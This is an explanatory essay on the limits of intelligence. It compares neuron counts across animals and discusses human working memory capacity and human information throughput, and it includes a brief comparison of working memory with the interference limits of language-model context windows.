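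In 2014 Evan MacLean and his colleagues compared absolute and relative brain size in 567 animals of 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes the two tasks they used. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then saw it moved to a new place and had to search there. In the other, it learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder to get food, then had to do the same with a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing at the food through the wall.

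National Geographic's *This is How You Study The Evolution of Animal Intelligence* reports that absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, both across all 36 species and among primates alone. Richard Byrne, who studies animal cognition, found this unsurprising, because a computer's power likewise depends on its components and not on the size of its case.

The evidence is weaker outside monkeys and apes. According to *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, only they beat chance when the food moved, and MacLean's own analysis found no link with brain size among the other mammals. The overall correlation may therefore come largely from one group that has big brains and does well on the tasks. The tasks are also undemanding. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* ranks holding back a movement as an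 easy form of self-control, much easier than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

### Counting neurons

Byrne's comparison suggests counting the brain's components directly. In stereology, the older method, researchers cut the tissue into thin slices, count the cells at sample sites in some of them, and scale up the counts to estimate the total for the whole brain.

In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a different method, the isotropic fractionator. Researchers grind brain tissue in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. A dye makes the nuclei glow, and shaking spreads them evenly through the liquid. Researchers then count the nuclei in a few tiny samples and scale up to the total volume to get the number of cells. An antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons shows what fraction of the cells are neurons.

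Using this method, Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found why extra neurons enlarge the cortex less in primates than in rodents. In most mammals, a cortex with more neurons also has larger ones, so each milligram contains fewer. In primates, the number per milligram falls only slightly as neurons are added. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports that cortical mass grows as the number of cortical neurons to the power of 1.58 in non-primates and 1.09 in primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore make the cortex about 38 times as heavy in non-primates and about 12 times as heavy in primates.

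The number of neurons in the cortex may explain why humans are more intelligent than animals with much larger brains. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, compared with 8 to 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans, 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees and 1.7 billion in rhesus monkeys.

### Elephants and whales

An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human. However, the blog post *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage" in the Cerebral Cortex?* (2026) explains that 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex weighs about twice as much as a human's but has only 5.6 billion neurons, slightly fewer than a chimpanzee's. The elephant figures come from half of one animal's brain.

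Elephants fit the theory only if it excludes cerebellar neurons. Herculano-Houzel's group suggests that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons control the trunk. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it, and the cerebellum contributes to thinking in humans.

Whales and dolphins are harder to judge because different counts of their cortical neurons give such different results. The table gives these counts in billions. The predictions assume that whales follow the same rule as cattle, giraffes and their other land relatives.

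| Species | Stereology | Isotropic fractionator | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | 12.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Short-finned pilot whale | – | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37.2 | – | about 3 |
| Killer whale | 43.1 | – | 4.7 |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the higher minke figure on poor sampling. This is a serious objection, because the earlier researchers examined only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. The two methods also roughly agree on the number of other cells in the minke cortex, which supports the lower count because a method that lost cells in general would have missed those too. However, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues based their lower count on only one minke whale, and Herculano-Houzel, a co-author, had already predicted a low number. She also edits the journal that published the count, although she took no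 part in its review.

Neuron counts in pilot whales pose problems for both sides of the debate. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* that long-finned pilot whales have more cortical neurons than humans. A 2018 dissertation used the isotropic fractionator, a cell-counting method, on the short-finned species and still found almost four times the predicted number. Herculano-Houzel told the blog's author that this brain had spent a very long time in preservative, which made it hard to tell neurons from other cells. Her group plans to count the neurons in a better-preserved beluga brain.

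The killer whale figure comes from Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit*. They had counted cells at four sites in the 1980s and multiplied the average density by the area and thickness of the cortex. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that this kind of average gives every layer of the cortex equal weight, although the outermost layer is thick and almost empty. The published count is nine times the predicted one, and equal weighting can explain only a small part of that gap. If the outer layer made up a third of the cortex and the others shared the rest equally, correcting the weights would lower the killer whale's average density by about a fifth. Unrepresentative sites could explain more of the gap.

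The low counts seem more likely to be right, because the minke fits a pattern that holds across many species. But raccoons have twice as many cortical neurons as the pattern predicts, and brown bears about a quarter as many. Without a good count from a dolphin or another toothed whale, nobody can be sure that humans have the most cortical neurons.

If killer whales really have 43 billion cortical neurons, the number of these neurons can't explain intelligence by itself, unless killer whales are far more intelligent than anyone has shown. Each of their neurons might do less. Minke whale neurons, for example, have shorter dendrites and fewer contact points for synapses than giraffe neurons. In that case, intelligence would depend on the properties of neurons as well as their number.

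### Birds with small brains

The intelligence of corvids, the crow family, is difficult to explain by brain size. Corvids and primates last shared an ancestor over 300 million years ago, according to *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, yet the two groups often do about equally well on cognitive tests. Some corvids plan for the future, and New Caledonian crows make tools. Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws did as well as great apes on the cylinder task, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results on a wider set of tests.

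Neuron counts make these results less surprising. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, and that a larger share of them are in the forebrain. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that performs many of the functions of the mammalian cortex. A chimpanzee's brain is about 32 times as heavy as a raven's but has only five or six times as many neurons in the corresponding region.

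A five- or sixfold difference is still large, and jackdaws have about half a billion pallial neurons, fewer than a tenth as many as chimpanzees. The cylinder task may be too easy to separate species that do well on it. It can also underestimate a species' self-control. Parrots wait for larger rewards but do poorly on the cylinder task, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor* raises the possibility that the task is at fault.

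A comparison among birds avoids some of these problems. In 2022 biologists published neuron counts for 111 bird species. They measured intelligence by innovation, using more than 4,400 published reports of wild birds eating a new food or finding food in a new way. They excluded owls, which are hard to observe at night, leaving 99 species. They also adjusted for how closely related the species were and how much researchers had studied each one.

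Bird species with more pallial neurons innovated more, even after the analysis allowed for body size. Neurons in the brainstem, which is less involved in thinking, predicted innovation less well. These results help explain why absolute and relative brain size have each seemed to predict intelligence, since birds with many pallial neurons tend to have brains that are large both in absolute terms and for their body size. Innovation reports are a crude measure, but they record what animals do in the wild, so the results don't depend on one laboratory task.

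The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün and his colleagues think that an animal's neuron count is a better predictor of how fast it learns than of what it can eventually do. They compared apes, corvids and pigeons in five areas of cognition. Pigeons have far fewer neurons than corvids, but with enough training they can match both corvids and apes on several tests. In one experiment, pigeons learned to put groups of one, two and three objects in order, then correctly ordered groups of up to nine. Apes and corvids seem to learn faster and to be better at adapting a rule to a new situation.

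This fits the evidence from jackdaws. It matters for enhancement because someone who learned twice as fast could master far more in a lifetime, even if other people could learn the same ideas. But passing the same test doesn't prove equal ability. A pigeon might learn through long practice what an ape works out, and most real problems don't allow thousands of practice trials.

### Adding distance and speed

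Dicke and Roth (2016), in *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence*, argue that the number of neurons is only part of the explanation. Among mammals, they find that intelligence best matches a combination of the number of cortical neurons, their packing density, the distance between them and the speed of their axons. A brain with close neurons and fast axons can complete more exchanges per second. Whales and elephants score low on this measure because their neurons are sparse and their axons slow, while corvids score high because their neurons are small and close together.

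This is a sensible account of how a brain might work, but it is hard to test. Packing density and distance are almost the same measurement, since neurons packed eight times as densely are half as far from their neighbours. It is also easier to fit an informal ranking of species with several factors than with one. In the bird study, species with more densely packed neurons innovated less, because larger brains had more neurons but packed them less closely. At least among birds, having more neurons seems to matter more than having them close together.

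### From apes to humans

Human brains are about three times as large as those of our chimpanzee-like ancestors, and people can do much that no ape can. This does not by itself show that making the brain larger again would bring a similar gain in ability.

By the primate rule, doubling the mass of the human brain would increase its cortical neurons by about 90 percent, from 16 to 31 billion. That would add 15 billion neurons, compared with the 10 billion or so that separate us from chimpanzees. If each extra neuron adds equally to intelligence, the gain would be 50 percent larger than the difference between chimpanzees and us, but only about 70 percent as large as that difference if each doubling adds equally. We can't tell which is right by comparing species, though Balasubramanian told Scientific American that adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns. The estimate of 31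 billion is also doubtful, because the same rule predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a human brain of normal size, about 50 percent more than we have.

The number of neurons also doesn't explain the whole gap between apes and humans. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. Although the children's brains were already more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause. They were much better at learning from others and understanding what others meant. Human adults are also far better than chimpanzees at physical problems, but they have had years of language and teaching.

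Language lets people pass on what they learn in detail, so each generation can start from what earlier ones discovered. Dicke and Roth describe it as an additional amplifier of intelligence. Human brains reached roughly their present size at least 200,000 years ago, but writing is only about 5,000 years old. Most of what people have learned to do since then came from accumulated knowledge, with no increase in brain size. If a larger brain helped our ancestors cross the threshold to language, part of the benefit of that enlargement could happen only once. A much larger brain might cross another threshold, but no one knows of one.

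The enlargement may still have been important. Apes raised among people and taught signs or symbols have not acquired anything close to a full human language, so culture needs a brain that can use it. But evolution had several million years to adjust the brain's wiring and development as it grew. Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind* reports that human nerves have thicker insulation than those of other species and conduct faster. A brain enlarged by medicine would get extra neurons without those adjustments, unless someone worked out how to make the adjustments too. Living people share nearly all of them, so differences among people are a safer guide to the effect of a modest enlargement. Those differences suggest a much smaller gain than the step from apes to humans does.

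## How much can a person hold in mind at once?

Brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the differences in intelligence test scores among healthy people. Working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep available for use over a few seconds, correlates much more strongly with those scores. It also limits thinking. For example, someone who multiplies 47 by 86 without paper has to remember the first partial product, 3,760, while working out the second.

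### From seven items to four

A simple test of working memory is to read out a list and ask the listener to repeat it. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, observed that people manage about seven items with many kinds of material. He asked whether the limit is on the number of items or on the information in them, measured in bits. One bit decides between two equally likely alternatives, so a random decimal digit contains 3.3 bits and a random word from a list of 1,000 contains about 10.

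| Material | Bits per item | Items recalled | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Decimal digits | 3.3 | 8 | 26 |
| Words from a list of 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of chunks, or familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each one contains. People who can recall eight digits can also recall five words, whereas a fixed limit in bits would allow only two or three.

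People can therefore remember more by making their chunks larger. Sidney Smith, whose experiment Miller describes, could repeat 12 digits when each was between 0 and 7. He practised turning every three binary digits into one such digit, so that 101 became 5 and 111 became 7. He could then repeat 36 binary digits, and with larger groups he reached about 40.

In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) put the real limit at about four chunks. In ordinary tests, people group items together and silently repeat them, which raises their scores. For example, "fbicbsibmirs" has 12 letters but only four chunks for someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. To prevent this, experimenters can show too many items too briefly for people to group them, or make people repeat one word aloud so that they can't rehearse. Cowan found that the average then falls to between three and five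 chunks in a wide variety of tasks.

*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments that separate two limits on memory. When people could rehearse and had to recall words in order, they recalled about eight, whether the words were separate or formed four previously learned pairs. When they couldn't rehearse, they recalled about three chunks, with a learned pair counting as one. The first limit probably reflects how much a person can repeat before it fades, and the second how much a person can hold without repeating it.

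The number also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports a limit of four to five for colours but only one to two for shaded cubes. A shaded cube may take up more than one chunk, but this is hard to check without an independent way to count chunks.

### Measuring capacity

Many researchers measure visual working memory with a change-detection test, which Steven Luck and Edward Vogel made popular in 1997. *Task-irrelevant abrupt onsets differentially impact value-related orienting and maintenance* used a typical version:

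1. The person looks at the centre of a blank screen for one second.
2. Three, six or eight coloured squares appear for a quarter of a second.
3. The screen goes blank for one second.
4. One square reappears in its old position, in either the same colour or a new one, and the person presses a key to report whether it changed.

A hit is a correct report of a change, and a false alarm is a report of a change that didn't happen. If N is the number of squares, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, Cowan's formula for capacity is:

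K = N × (H − F)

To see why, suppose a person remembers K of the N squares. The tested square is one of them with probability K/N, and in that case the person always answers correctly. Otherwise the person guesses "change" with probability g. The hit rate is therefore H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g and the false-alarm rate is F = (1 − K/N)g, so H − F = K/N.

For example, someone who sees six squares and scores 80 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms has a capacity of 6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3.6 squares. That person remembers 60 percent of the squares and guesses "change" half the time when tested on the others.

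Luck and Vogel found that people could remember about four colours. They did equally well with four objects that each had four features, or 16 features in all. This suggested that only the number of objects matters, but later experiments found that extra features also reduce accuracy.

*How to measure working memory capacity in the change detection paradigm* (Rouder, Morey and colleagues, 2011) describes some flaws in the formula. The formula can't give a capacity higher than the number of squares in the test. If equal numbers of people have capacities of three, four and five, a test with four squares gives an average of 3.67 instead of 4. The formula also counts every lapse of attention as a failure of memory. In one experiment with only two squares, all 23 participants made at least one mistake in 180 trials, which would imply that each had a capacity below two.

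### Slots or a shared resource

Cowan's formula assumes that a person either remembers a square well enough to answer correctly or knows nothing about it. This is the slots theory, in which working memory has a few places that each hold one item. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* contrasts it with the resource theory, which Paul Bays, Masud Husain and Wei Ji Ma have developed in different versions. In the resource theory, working memory has no maximum number of items. All the items share a limited resource, so each extra item makes the memory of the others less precise. With many items, the memories are so vague that people seem to be guessing.

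The theories predict different results when people become more willing to report a change. With slots, this affects only their guesses, so hits and false alarms rise by the same amount, and a graph of one against the other is a straight line. If memories vary in strength, the graph should be a curve. Rouder, Morey and colleagues (2008), in *An assessment of fixed-capacity models of visual working memory*, found straight lines. But Williams, Robinson and colleagues, in *You Cannot “Count” How Many Items People Remember in Visual Working Memory*, object that studies of this kind covered too narrow a range of willingness to tell the theories apart. They asked people how confident they were in each answer, and the results fitted the theory that memories vary continuously in strength. They also raised K by about 30 percent by making people more or less willing to report a change, without changing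 the underlying memory.

A 2009 experiment by Bays and Husain is perhaps the strongest challenge to the theory that people hold items in four fixed slots, according to Thiele, Pratte and Rouder (2011), one of whom defends the theory. People saw an array of coloured squares, and half a second later one square reappeared slightly to the left or right. Bays and Husain reported perfect performance even with many squares, which four fixed slots can't explain.

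K is therefore unreliable as a literal count of items. Nearly everyone in the debate now accepts that people remember one item more precisely than three, but they still disagree about whether there is also a maximum number. This matters for enhancement because, on the resource theory, improving working memory would mainly mean making it more precise. If that precision comes from averaging, halving the error would take about four times as many neurons, as with ion channels.

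### What sets the limit

Memories fading with time wouldn't explain the limit of about four items. Cowan cites experiments in which people could reliably check only three or four items for a change once the gap between two displays reached about a third of a second. Longer gaps didn't lower the number further.

Interference is a more likely cause of the limit. Items with similar features may overwrite one another or become confused, so each extra item makes the others harder to retrieve. Cowan thinks overwriting explains the limit better for lists than for displays that show everything at once. He suspects that the limit is in attention, which on his account can select only about four chunks from everything active in memory.

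Some neurons continue to fire while a person holds something in mind, but a shortage of energy to keep them active doesn't explain why the limit is as low as four. During the blank delay in a change-detection test, the voltage that electrodes record over the back of the head grows as the number of squares rises from one to three, then levels off near the person's capacity. Lennie estimated from the brain's energy budget that only about one cortical neuron in 312 can be strongly active at a time, but that is still about 60 million neurons. The limit seems more likely to arise because the active groups overlap or inhibit one another, which is again a form of interference.

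In 1995 John Lisman and Marco Idiart proposed that the brain keeps memories apart by activating them in turn. The neurons for one item spike together during one cycle of a fast rhythm, those for the next item spike during the next cycle, and a slower rhythm restarts the sequence. If the fast rhythm runs at 40 Hz, there is room for six or seven items when the slow one runs at 6 Hz, but only four when it runs at 10 Hz. Because the theory can produce either number, its agreement with the data is weak evidence for it. *Theta-alpha cross-frequency synchronization facilitates working memory control* describes a different model based on rhythms, which can store any number of objects but handles them less reliably as the number grows.

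On Lisman and Idiart's theory, neural tissue would set this limit. A 40 Hz cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, and it couldn't be much shorter because the membranes of human neurons take about 10 milliseconds to respond to their inputs. Slowing the other rhythm would make room for more items, but each would be reactivated less often and might fade in between.

### How people differ

In the experiment with three, six or eight squares, the median capacity was 3.16 items and individual scores ranged from 1.78 to 4.89. Some of this spread is measurement error, but people seem to differ by more than one item.

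Single tests of working memory typically correlate at about 0.3 to 0.5 with tests of reasoning. When researchers combine several tests of each to reduce measurement error, estimates range from about 0.5 to above 0.8. Even a correlation of 0.7 would leave about half of the variation in reasoning unexplained. Both kinds of test also require concentration, so the correlation doesn't prove that being able to hold a fifth chunk would make someone reason better. Scores based on K also partly reflect how willing people are to report a change, as Williams and colleagues found.

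### Can people raise it?

Most people can learn to remember far more of one kind of material. In the late 1970s, the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson trained Steve Faloon to recall strings of digits. Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* describes him as a typical Carnegie Mellon undergraduate. He could recall seven digits at first, 38 after about six months, and 70 a year later (Chase and Ericsson, 1979). *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports 79 digits after more than 230 hours of practice, and he eventually passed 80.

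Faloon was a keen runner, and he remembered many groups of three or four digits as running times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six, so his general capacity hadn't grown. Chase and Ericsson explain that he had learned to store digits in long-term memory and retrieve them quickly enough to use it like working memory. His talent wasn't unique. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes training two people with average spans on lists of 80 to 90 digits. They turned the digits into historical dates or objects and pictured these in a series of familiar places.

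Cowan reports that a computer model of chess memory best fitted players at different skill levels when it could hold three or four chunks. On that account, stronger players recognise larger patterns but don't hold more of them at once, and expertise in general may work the same way.

Other training programmes try to increase working memory itself. People improve a lot on the tasks they practise, but meta-analyses have found little or no far transfer (improvement on very different tasks, such as reasoning tests). *Mechanisms of Cognitive Change* found that training improved the quality of the items people held in visual working memory but not their number. This would be a real gain if the resource theory is right, although remembering shapes more precisely is a much narrower improvement than higher intelligence.

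Researchers have also tried to change the brain's rhythms by passing weak currents through the scalp. *The critical role of phase difference in theta oscillation* tested people on displays of ten coloured squares and concluded that visual working memory depends critically on the relative timing of a slow rhythm on the two sides of the brain. But the gains from stimulation have generally been small and inconsistent, and no method has produced a large, lasting increase in capacity.

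Someone doing a multiplication can write down a number such as 3,760 instead of holding it in mind, or have software do the calculation. But neither paper nor software lets a person consider more things at once. To see how six parts of an argument affect one another, a reader still has to bring them to mind a few at a time or learn to think of several as one.

### How this compares with a context window

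A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can consider at once. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Leading models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some accept a million or more, enough for several long novels.

Comparing a million tokens directly with four chunks would be misleading, because a token is often only part of a word, while one chunk can stand for a whole theory that a person has spent years learning. The context window also serves as both memory and written notes, because the exact text stays in it and the model can draw on any part of it each time it produces a token. A person with a long document can look back at only one passage at a time.

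But a model doesn't necessarily make good use of everything in its context window. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of changing values, like a record in which a patient's blood pressure is first 120, then 128, then 125. Each of 46 labels had between 3 and 400 successive values, and the model had to give the latest value for each. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount every time the number of values doubled. Medium-sized models started with perfect scores, but all except one dropped to zero at 400 values per label. The largest models stayed fairly accurate.

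The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same label, and telling the models to ignore those values hardly helped. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun added more competing values but kept the text the same length, so length alone can't explain the failures. Models with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) resisted interference better, but models with longer context windows did not.

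People suffer from this kind of interference too. Wang and Sun cite evidence that the harm levels off after a certain point, perhaps because people can detach an old value from its label. They conclude that the models have a bottleneck similar to human working memory. The similarity is limited, because no one could keep the latest values of 46 labels in working memory, and an unaided person would fail the full test long before the largest models did.

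These results come from models from mid-2025 or earlier. *Learning to Forget* (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved, but most of its evidence comes from Wang and Sun's experiment and from studies from 2024. Newer models may well do better, since larger models already did better than smaller ones. A model that can run code could also avoid the problem by writing a short program that overwrites each old value when a new one arrives. A person could use the same program, but would still have to read the 46 answers and could keep only a few of them in mind.

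## How fast can a person take in information and act on it?

Someone who leaves a calculation to software still has to read the answer and decide what to do with it. Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed decades of measurements of how fast people take in information and act on it in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, and estimated the rate at about 10 bits per second. A typical American home internet connection downloads about 262 million bits per second, according to The New York Times (2024).

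### Counting bits in behaviour

Behavioural throughput is the rate at which a person's choices resolve uncertainty about the outcome of a task. Suppose an observer tries to predict what someone will do in the next second and gives each possible action i a probability p_i. The observer's uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Eight equally likely actions give an entropy of 3 bits. If one action is much more likely than the rest, the entropy is lower, because an observer can usually guess what will happen.

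Entropy also depends on how finely the observer distinguishes one action from another. A typist might strike a key in 91 milliseconds or in 92, and counting these as different actions would add bits without changing the text. The task defines which differences matter. To allow for errors, Zheng and Meister subtract the uncertainty an observer would still have after learning the task and everything the person had done so far. This uncertainty is zero if the person makes no mistakes.

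Their main example is a fast typist who copies a handwritten English text at 120 words per minute:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English contains only about 1 bit per character. A choice among 26 equally likely letters contains 4.7 bits, but letters in English are very predictable. After "informati", for example, few readers need to see the next two letters. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. If 10 bits per second were the only limit, they would manage about two random letters a second.

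Most people type more slowly. In a Finnish study, 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words per minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

### From card memory to conversation

Zheng and Meister made similar calculations for many other activities.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Responding to one of several lights | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris | about 7 |
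| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft, a fast strategy game | 10 |
| Moving the hand between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Tommy Cherry inspected a scrambled Rubik's Cube for 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a pack of 52 cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2^226 possible orders, so the champion took in about 17.7 bits per second.

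These feats suggest that slow fingers aren't the main limit. Inspecting a cube takes little movement, yet the rate is close to a typist's. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says the voice isn't a tight bottleneck either. How long people must remember the information also doesn't seem to matter much. The card champion couldn't start recalling the pack until five minutes after first seeing it, while Cherry needed his information for only about ten seconds, but the champion's rate was higher.

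The rates in the table range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, and some are doubtful. The reading rate assumes that the eyes take in 7 to 9 new letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds, which is 340 to 540 words per minute. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, give an average of 238 words per minute for non-fiction, or about 20 bits per second. The object rate comes from an experiment in which people saw 16 drawings for half a second, and most could name two. Two nouns from a vocabulary of 1,000 contain about 20 bits, which over half a second is 40 bits per second. But people could keep working out what they had seen after the drawings disappeared, so the true rate is probably lower.

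The Tetris figure of 7 bits per second may be too low. Zheng and Meister allow for 36 possible placements of a piece, which is 5.2 bits, and three or four pieces per second. Together these give 16 to 21 bits per second.

Ordinary people tend to score near the bottom of the range in simple laboratory tasks. The 30-year-olds in Der and Deary's study took 539 milliseconds to choose among four buttons. Each choice carries 2 bits, so their rate was 3.7 bits per second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates that people can select and prioritise information at 3 to 4 bits per second. People pointing with a mouse reach about 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second, according to *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

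### A billion bits in

The senses can take in far more information than people use. A cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can change its voltage about 20 times per second over a range roughly 100 times as large as its random noise. Its capacity is therefore about 20 × log₂(100²), or 270 bits per second. The 6 million cones in one eye can together carry 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to 1 billion and conclude that people use about one bit in every hundred million.

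That ratio exaggerates the puzzle. It compares the most that the cones could transmit with what people actually do, and neighbouring cones usually receive similar light. It also counts every detectable signal from the eye, but only the task-relevant part of behaviour. Zheng and Meister themselves estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite recordings from guinea pig eyes that give about 10 million when scaled up to the human eye. Even the lower figure is a million times as much as a typist uses.

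### One choice at a time

The eye sends about a million signals to the brain in parallel, but people seem to make decisions one at a time. Much of the evidence comes from the psychological refractory period, a delay that occurs when people have to respond to two things in quick succession. (It is unrelated to a neuron's refractory period.) In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low. Shortly afterwards a letter appears, and the person presses the matching key. The sooner the letter follows the tone, the longer the person takes to respond to the letter.

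The usual explanation is that people can perceive one thing while responding to another, but can't choose two responses at once. Suppose that perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 200 and moving 100, so either task alone takes 400. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has perceived it by 150 milliseconds after the tone, but can't start choosing a response to it until 300, when the choice about the tone is finished. The second choice lasts until 500, and the person presses the key at 600, which is 550 milliseconds after the letter appeared instead of the usual 400. If the letter appears at least 200 milliseconds after the tone, the person can respond to it without waiting.

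When people make two choices in quick succession, the second is delayed, an effect called the psychological refractory period. Practice can shorten the delay considerably. Some psychologists think the brain works on both choices at once and each slows the other, which would produce delays similar to those expected if the second choice had to wait for the first. The evidence that choices interfere with each other is therefore stronger than the evidence for a strict queue. *Artificial Stupidity* lists the psychological refractory period as one of three bottlenecks in the brain, along with visual short-term memory and the attentional blink, in which people who have just noticed one item often miss another that follows within about half a second.

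Slower kinds of thinking also seem to be serial. At a noisy party, people can follow any one of several conversations but not all of them. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although a player who could examine hundreds at once would have a huge advantage. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister says the gap between the information rates of the senses and of behaviour would be less striking if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second.

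### Explanations that fall short

One common explanation is that neurons are unreliable, so the brain needs huge numbers of them to do anything accurately. Zheng and Meister reply that single neurons are very precise. One optic nerve fibre can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond, and a single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as well as the whole monkey can.

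They also doubt that the brain keeps many spare copies of the same neuron. Each point in a primate's field of view has just one retinal neuron of each type, with little overlap. They add that a small stroke in the visual cortex can blind a person to part of the scene. But a stroke is poor evidence against spare copies, because it kills a whole patch of neighbouring neurons, including any spares.

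Zheng and Meister object to psychologists' common claim that tasks compete for a limited resource in the brain. They argue that nobody has identified the resource, and that the functions involved don't seem to need many neurons. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of simple decisions. AlexNet, an image-recognition program, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 simulated units. A fruit fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons, yet it can fly, find food and mate. The human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and decisions, has about as many neurons as 5,000 flies.

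These comparisons show that a brain has room for many simple decision circuits, but not that it has room for many trains of human thought, because a person can take on a new task after hearing one sentence of instructions, which neither AlexNet nor a fly can do.

Evolution might explain why thinking is serial. The first nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from danger. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so it needs to make only one decision at a time about where to go. If abstract thought evolved from the same system, it may have inherited this limit. Zheng and Meister find this explanation plausible but incomplete, since it doesn't identify what in the brain's circuits causes the limit today.

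One hypothesis is that the prefrontal cortex needs so many neurons because it constantly switches between tasks. A driver looks from the road to a mirror to the speedometer, and needs a different few bits of information from each. Making tea involves about 45 small subtasks. Selecting the right information and sending it to the right place each time might take a lot of circuitry. Nobody has tested this properly, because most experiments train an animal or a person to repeat one simple task. The hypothesis would explain the large number of neurons better than the low rate at which people process information.

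### What the 10 bits leave out

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had ignored the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". He and Andrew Pruszynski later developed the objection in a published comment. As Xie and Alanwar summarise the objection, unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput.

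By a rough estimate from Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, describing a person's posture as it changes takes about 465 bits per second. The estimate assumes that each of 14 major groups of joints can take 10 positions, and that a new position is possible 10 times per second, which gives 14 × log₂(10) × 10. It also treats every posture as equally likely and unrelated to the one before. Real joints move together and can't jump between positions, which lowers the figure, but they have far more than 10 positions each, which raises it.

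Zheng and Meister's paper already allows for fast motor control. They distinguish an "outer brain", which handles rapid sensory and motor signals, from an "inner brain", which uses a few bits to choose what to do, and their limit applies to the inner brain. The objection is therefore right about the human body as a whole, and "the information throughput of a human being" is too broad a description of what they measured. The objection matters less for enhancement, since people hope to improve reasoning rather than balance.

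Unconscious learning might also exceed 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted to a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the usual 180, but learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Because the stripes are one very simple pattern, the experiment is weak evidence about how much a child absorbs from hearing people talk. Zheng and Meister's estimate that a person could learn at most 4 gigabytes in 100 years without sleep assumes that unconscious learning is no faster than 10 bits per second.

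A more serious objection for enhancement is that task-relevant bits may be a poor measure of thinking, because they reflect only the choice a person makes and not the work of reaching it. A chess player who takes ten minutes to choose among 32 legal moves produces 5 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per second. That is a thousandth of a typist's rate, but no one would conclude that the player did a thousandth of the thinking.

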